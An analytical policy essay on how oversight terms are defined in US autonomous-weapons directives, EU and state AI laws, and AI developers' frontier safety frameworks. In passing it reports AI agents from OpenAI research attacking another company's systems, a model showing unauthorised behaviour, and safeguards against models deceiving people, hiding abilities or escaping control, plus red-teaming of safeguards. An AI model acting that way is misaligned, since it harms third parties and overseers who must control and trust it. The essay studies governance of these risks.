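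Harm is the better definition of effective oversight because it exposes the arrangement that the checklist lets through. But it shares a weakness with the draft standard, because the result depends on the hospital as much as on the software. A vendor might test its product with rested specialists who read every scan, and a hospital might then give it to one tired doctor who opens only the flagged ones. The vendor's account of its test would be true, but someone would have to repeat the test in the hospital to catch the difference. The Commission could ask for that in its guidelines on Article 26.

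## "Appropriate" human judgment over weapons

The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, so the committee defining "effective" oversight has no say over weapons. Since November 2012, the main US policy on the subject, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, has required weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judges, regulators and outside auditors have helped define "reasonable" and "adequate", but they have had almost no part in defining this phrase, because the directive is an internal order and the officials who apply it work for the department that wrote it.

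### Two reviews by senior officials

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the second version of a Department of Defense directive. Its glossary defines "operator", "fielding" and "failure", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment".

It does define an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous if an officer fires it at a formation that scouts have reported, and autonomous if the officer sends it to circle over a valley for an hour and attack any tank of a certain model.

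Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. In the first review, the officials verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment when the weapon is used as planned. In the second, they verify that the controls, training and tactics have been shown to allow that judgment. They also check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

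These checks give the phrase some content, since a weapon that nobody could confine to an area or a period would fail under any interpretation. But the directive doesn't limit the size of the area or the length of the period. An officer who sends the missile over one square kilometre for ten minutes knows roughly what it will find there, but one who sends it over 400 square kilometres for a day may not. The reviewers decide case by case whether the second officer has exercised enough judgment.

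Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, and the list of exemptions has changed since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The examples below are hypothetical.

| Use of the weapon | Senior review under the 2012 text | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a formation of tanks that an officer has selected | No | No |
| Missile sent to find any tank of a certain model | Yes | Yes |
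| Automatic gun that protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles, with a sailor able to stop it | No | No |
| The same gun protecting an uncrewed ship, with a remote operator able to stop it | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that selects people as targets | Yes | Yes |

Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment, but the military branch developing the weapon decides what is appropriate without the three officials. Because the exemptions depend on how developers intend to use a weapon, developers have some influence over whether they face a review, much as New York employers do when they set the weight of a hiring score.

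### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 a Pentagon official wrote in a statement to the news site NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". The missile over the valley picks its tank without any human contribution, so nobody is in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense. The directive permits such a missile once senior officials have approved it. The official's statement is still true if the critical decision is the launch, since somebody has to activate the weapon, but in that sense a landmine also has a human in the loop.

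The drafters had good practical reasons to avoid the phrase "human in the loop". Warships have long carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically. Suppose a ship detects five missiles six kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second. They would arrive in 20 seconds, so a sailor who had to approve every shot would have four seconds per missile. A rule that required a human in the loop would either ban such guns or turn approval into a reflex. American diplomats gave a more general reason at United Nations talks in 2018, arguing that "appropriate" is a flexible word because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. On this view, people exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if they do not control it by hand.

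A person in the loop does not guarantee much judgment either, as the experiments on reviewers showed. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per attack, but nobody outside the military knows how many teams there were or how long they spent. In the same period, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date. The strike shows that a human can approve a target without noticing that the information behind it is wrong. It does not show that the software was at fault, because outdated data can also mislead a planner who uses no AI.

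### "Meaningful human control"

In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed a rival phrase, arguing that people must keep "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase soon entered the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers.

Several people then tried to define it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, proposed a definition in 2015. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote one for Article 36 in 2016. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a more abstract account in 2018, and the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended concrete limits on autonomous weapons in 2021. The practical differences between these proposals are easiest to see in the example of the missile over the valley.

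| Proposal | What it would require for the missile over the valley |
|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | The officer makes a conscious decision, knows enough about the valley and the missile to judge that the attack is lawful, and has trained on a tested design |
| Roff and Moyes | The technology is predictable, the officer has accurate information, someone can intervene in time, and someone is accountable |
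| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The missile responds to the reasons that should matter, such as a crew surrendering, and a person who understands the system is responsible for what it does |
| Red Cross | The missile attacks only military objects and never people, within limits of time and area, and people can supervise it and intervene |

A missile without a radio link could meet Horowitz and Scharre's definition, because they define control by what people know and do before launch. It would fail Roff and Moyes's definition, because nobody could call it back. The directive would allow it after review if it stopped at its time or area limit. The main practical question behind the two phrases is therefore whether a person must be able to stop the weapon after launch.

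Military powers object that "control" suggests someone steering the weapon, which can make it less accurate, and that a fixed minimum would rule out useful defences. Russia has argued that each state should choose its own form of control. Campaigners reply that "appropriate" sets no minimum, so a military can decide that the appropriate level of human judgment for a particular weapon is close to none. The campaigners are right about the wording, but a definition of control as mild as Horowitz and Scharre's would forbid little that the directive allows.

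US allies have mixed the two vocabularies. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, one British policy document calls for "appropriate human oversight", while another refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in Geneva in favour of "meaningful human control", but Australia did not join. The draft under negotiation there combined the nouns as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Any one state can block an agreement in these talks, so a phrase that each side can read in its own way is most likely to stay in the text. The convention's review conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026 and gave the talks a new mandate, but did not decide whether the result will be legally binding.

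### What the 2023 rewrite changed

The 2023 directive repeats the 2012 sentence on human judgment almost word for word. Horowitz, who by then directed the Pentagon office responsible for the rewrite, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He said the aim was a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon.

Some changes to the surrounding text made it stricter. The 2012 version required weapons to finish their attacks within the intended time, and the new one added the intended area. Reviewers must now consider risks to people and things that are not targets. A weapon that officials have already approved needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, while the AI Act exempts an existing system from its rules as long as its design stays the same.

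Other changes loosened the text. The 2012 measures were supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, but the 2023 measures only have to give "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is more honest, because no test can rule out every failure, but "sufficient" is also vague, and officials must decide what it means. The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels narrows the scope of the senior review. In 2012 the deputy secretary could not waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every weapon.

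The new text also drops the 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The omission probably matters less than it seems, since a weapon designed to do that would count as autonomous and would normally need a review. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the definition of an autonomous weapon no longer has the word "human" before "operator", but this has no effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

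*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" is. Weapon developers seem to have had a similar complaint about the process. The original was 15 pages, and the new version is 24 and adds a flowchart and a working group that advises on whether a weapon needs review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that these additions would help developers and that the rewrite imposed no major new limits. If so, the old text had probably discouraged some developers who could not tell what it required, much as uncertain copyright law leads film-makers to buy licences they may not need.

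### A 90-day order

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

The memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command and remain consistent with a policy of faster AI adoption. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, and it refers to human oversight only once, in a complaint that competitors use military AI with little regard for it. Its nearest equivalent to human judgment is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". A commander who switches off a faulty drone fleet the next day could meet that definition. The memorandum also leaves accountability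 with commanders and heads of agencies, which has the advantage that a particular person answers for each use. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this puts accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he wanted answers by June 26. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that the 2023 version was meant to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on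 reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that hit the wrong thing, but reliability is different from human judgment, and a commander with a very reliable weapon has an argument for exercising less judgment.

The deadline fell on September 3. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner that week, described the update as still to come. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 wording remains the latest public version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may never become public. When CMS lowered its thresholds for electronic health records, it had to publish each change with reasons, but the Pentagon has no such duty when it rewrites its directive.

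### The Senate's list of functions

Congress could put the phrase into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that most of the wording came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

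NOTUS objects that the bill does not describe what that judgment would look like, but the bill does list functions that weapons must have. Human operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end its attack, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected its targets. Read literally, these requirements would rule out a missile that nobody can control after launch, so the bill would move American law toward what campaigners mean by control while keeping the Pentagon's word, "judgment". The bill has the same weakness as the list of abilities in the EU's AI Act, because a stop button meets the requirement even if the operator has 500 drones to watch.

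The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. It would make the senior reviews a legal requirement and set up a central record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that weapons work as expected, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

For some decisions, legislators have chosen rules instead of legal standards. The committee's draft forbids using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) would ban that and two other military uses of AI, on the grounds that some command decisions are too consequential for machines. Such bans are easier to write for nuclear weapons because navies do not need to launch them within four seconds of detecting a missile.

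The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would close a large gap, because the directive covers only weapons. Planning software that recommends targets to a staff officer falls outside it, even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation. Just Security reports that the military has used AI in targeting since at least 2019, through a system called Maven. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong protections in the final bill.

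### Anthropic's contract

A supplier can also fix the meaning of a vague term by putting a definite limit in its contract. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its limits. In February and March the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company, and a legal battle followed.

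Under the directive, the three officials could approve a fully autonomous weapon if they found the level of human judgment appropriate, but Anthropic's contract terms would have barred them from using Claude in it. The phrase "any lawful use" removes that restriction. It also limits the Pentagon only to what the law allows, and the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. A supplier that accepts the phrase therefore accepts whatever the Pentagon considers appropriate, unless Congress or a treaty sets a limit.

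The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but not the directors of a software company, and troops could die if a supplier switched off a system mid-operation. NSPM-11 generalises this concern by requiring agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of at most a year. These provisions address more than sudden shutdowns, since a company can agree never to switch off its software and still refuse in advance to supply it for certain weapons.

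Contract limits have weaknesses too. They bind only one supplier, so the Pentagon can buy from another, and they need definitions. The central complaint of *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) is that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under the directive, even a ship's defensive gun is autonomous although a sailor can stop it, so a ban on "fully" autonomous weapons could cover many weapons or very few. The litigation is unlikely to help, because it concerns how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, not how much human judgment is appropriate.

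### Decisions that outsiders cannot see

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The reviewers had therefore gone more than six years without formally deciding what "appropriate" required. Perhaps the military was not yet building such weapons, or perhaps developers kept their designs semi-autonomous to avoid the review. If developers were avoiding it, the review procedure restrained them more than any requirement about human judgment did.

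In August 2023, an official confirmed that the new approval process had started but would not describe it because the information was classified. Every approval since then must have included a finding that some level of human judgment was appropriate. Those findings probably guide later ones, as precedents do in court, but only people with security clearance can read them. People outside the Pentagon therefore cannot tell whether officials now accept an arrangement they once rejected.

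The visible evidence is mixed. The sentence on human judgment has not changed in 14 years, and its wording was deliberately left open, with flexibility as the stated reason. The scope of the senior review has narrowed slightly. The most worrying evidence concerns the people responsible for the checking. The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's principles on responsible AI, one of which calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the office overseeing those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The GAO's October report also covered weapon projects, including ones for recognising targets. Officials admitted that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely, according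 to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The report is the closest thing to an outside audit so far, but it examined the AI guidelines and did not assess whether any weapon left enough to human judgment.

Pressure is growing for an interpretation of "appropriate" that costs less to satisfy. Hegseth plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin work in October 2027 under a November 30 memo. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission is to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means spending less than the enemy loses. Human operators are a large part of that cost. In a hypothetical case, keeping 1,000 drones in the air around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take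 3,000 operators at one per drone, but 60 at one per 50 drones. The directive would allow either arrangement if the reviewers found it appropriate.

Experts interviewed by Small Wars Journal (2026) disagreed about where human judgment should enter, since designers can build some checks into a weapon before anyone uses it. One of them, Tsotniashvili, argued that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". Ambiguity does serve the Pentagon's interest today, although it may have made developers too cautious before 2023.

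More disclosure would make it easier to tell whether the standard is falling. A provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, giving the reasons and describing the weapon. Part of the notice could be classified. But the provision covers only waivers, not ordinary approvals, so officials who decided that one operator for 50 drones was "appropriate" would not have to report that decision.

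## "Sufficient" safeguards in AI developers' own frameworks

Companies that build the most capable AI models write their own safety promises, decide what satisfies them and can rewrite them, just as the Pentagon can with its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". They make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do before it trains or releases such a model. The frameworks are public, so outsiders can at least compare versions.

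In most frameworks, the company sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, such as helping people with basic training to make a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company has to put safeguards in place before going further. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each one, and be prepared to pause if the measures were not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine developers with such thresholds. Some companies define them quite precisely, and xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Vague words such as "sufficient" usually appear in the last step, when somebody decides whether the safeguards are enough.

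### From "acceptable levels" to a "strong argument"

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The table compares versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.4 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that carry the duty | Measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels" | A "strong argument" that the model is safe | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
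| When the duty applies | Before Anthropic trains or deploys a model capable of catastrophic harm | When Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same | Before release at the "High" threshold, and during development at "Critical" |
| What holds regardless of rivals | The whole promise, on its face | The company's own, more modest plans | The whole promise, with an exception described below |

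Suppose Anthropic develops a model whose risks it can't reduce to an acceptable level, while a rival is about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards. The 2025 promise, read literally, required Anthropic to stop. Under the 2026 text, it may continue if it keeps to its own plans, and it would publish a report explaining whether it believed the benefits justified the risks. The policy now allows something it once ruled out, so it has loosened by the test used for the other terms. Weighing risks against benefits also resembles Judge Hand's formula, except that the company estimates both and receives part of the benefit.

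Anthropic's stated reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's models add 1 percentage point a year to the risk of a catastrophe and a careless rival's add 4. If the careful developer stops, the total falls from 5 points to 4. Stopping makes the world less safe only if the rival's own risk then rises by more than a point, perhaps because it can no longer copy the careful developer's safety research. Anthropic may have that much influence, but it is hard to measure, and a careless company could use the same argument to justify continuing.

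In exchange, Anthropic now publishes risk reports on its models and goals with target dates, both of which outsiders can check. One goal from February 2026 was to become at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The scope narrowed at each step, much as it did in the invented bank. The policy refers to safeguards on released models in general, the goal covered only the filters for chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison used to show that the goal was met covered only the biological ones. Still, the goal had a date and a test, unlike "acceptable levels".

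Some of the new thresholds are definite too. Anthropic would count its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as crossed if progress doubled, meaning two years' progress in one, for reasons that plausibly include automation. If developers' effective computing scale had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year. Once the threshold is crossed, at least one "disinterested" outsider must review the company's risk report. Anthropic revised this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons before it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The report lists the changes, so readers can see that a threshold has moved, as doctors could when CMS lowered its percentages, but Anthropic both sets the thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them.

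Supporters of the original policy disagree about how much was lost. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, describes the idea's first aim as a "forcing function", meaning that a company that had promised not to train a more capable model without certain safeguards would hurry to build them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, holds that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

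### The wording that OpenAI called "ambiguous"

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 version replaced this score with a judgment that the risks are "sufficiently minimized". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

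Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and remains more protective than that developer. Anthropic's clause on competitors, by contrast, commits the company to stricter measures when others take them. Under both, what a company owes the public depends partly on what its rivals do, much as a doctor's duty once depended on what other doctors did.

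In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, challenged OpenAI's reading of its own framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The framework required extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

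OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. On its reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests and its own experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

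OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters intended, because a clause about models that escape control makes more sense for a model that can act alone for a long time. But OpenAI published this narrower reading in the same document that justified the release, and there was no neutral body to choose between the two readings. When LabMD and the FTC disagreed about a "reasonable" security programme, independent judges heard the dispute.

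### Laws that rely on companies' promises

The dispute mattered legally because California had begun to enforce such documents a month earlier. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires major developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The framework must cover the risk of catastrophic incidents, which the law defines as those that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Violations can cost millions of dollars.

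SB 53 thus judges mainly whether a company does what it promised. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described this as a low floor, because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Singer and colleagues (2026) defend the design in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may entrench bad policies, and that companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets companies choose their methods while the state gathers evidence and checks their statements. They add that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be.

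That question matters because a law that enforces promises penalises developers for making specific ones. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation because the framework linked certain safeguards to a certain rating. It would have had a much weaker basis for the accusation if the framework had promised only to minimise risks "sufficiently". Companies that reported weak accounting controls were sued more often than those that kept quiet, and lawyers may similarly advise AI developers to write less.

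Both companies have since separated their legal promises from their own policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its duties under SB 53 and EU law. OpenAI (2026) explained that its Preparedness Framework would remain the basis of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate documents, and its main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning. A company has good reason to separate the two if it wants to promise more than the law requires without exposing every experiment to a lawsuit. But the separation probably narrows the scope of enforcement. If a company breaks its main policy but keeps to the legal one, the state may have to rely on the ban on misleading statements.

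The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so courts would have had to judge the safeguards themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. As in Colorado, they dropped the general duty before anyone had to comply with it, and they replaced most of the text with duties close to California's.

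The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, finished in July 2025, comes closest to requiring that a framework's content be judged. Companies can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Signatories decide in advance which risks are acceptable, take "appropriate" safety measures, and go ahead only if the remaining risks are acceptable. They must assess both whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. The European Commission receives the framework and can question it. The companies still write the first definition of "acceptable", as European providers of high-risk systems will when they certify their own products.

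In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI after AI agents from its research had attacked another company's systems in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. These are only allegations. The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Under public nuisance law, a court can consider whether the conduct endangered people, regardless of what the company had promised. A judge may therefore use a law much older than SB 53 to decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate.

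### A higher bar in autumn 2026

OpenAI tightened its practice before the lawsuit. In August, it paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed these changes to the July incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

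On September 28 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star".

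OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the new practice. Models and their safeguards must now pass one safety review before they move from research to use by employees and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The 2025 framework had applied its safeguard requirement mostly at release, and during development only for "Critical" models. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and says its stricter evidence requirements slow releases. An accident, rather than a regulator or a new law, appears to have caused most of this tightening.

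Outsiders cannot tell how strict the standard is. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity. It may have had much better safeguards than the model OpenAI held back, or OpenAI may have accepted somewhat more risk. "Sufficiently minimized" fits both explanations. A published error rate or a pass mark on an outside test would help distinguish them, just as planted refusals would show whether the bank's officers catch mistakes.

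Anthropic's conduct also became stricter than its written policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had rewritten its policy because it would not promise to hold back alone. The pause shows that a looser text does not always lead to looser behaviour. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, whereas breaking the 2025 promise would at least have been a visible breach. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps.

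OpenAI has offered to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support", including on when development should slow or stop. Under a proposal summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show "adequate" safeguards at each of a series of thresholds. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it. A common rule would weaken the argument that a careful company only loses ground by stopping. It would also let the companies define "adequate" for one another, and no public authority could reject their definition, whereas the European Commission can reject a technical standard.
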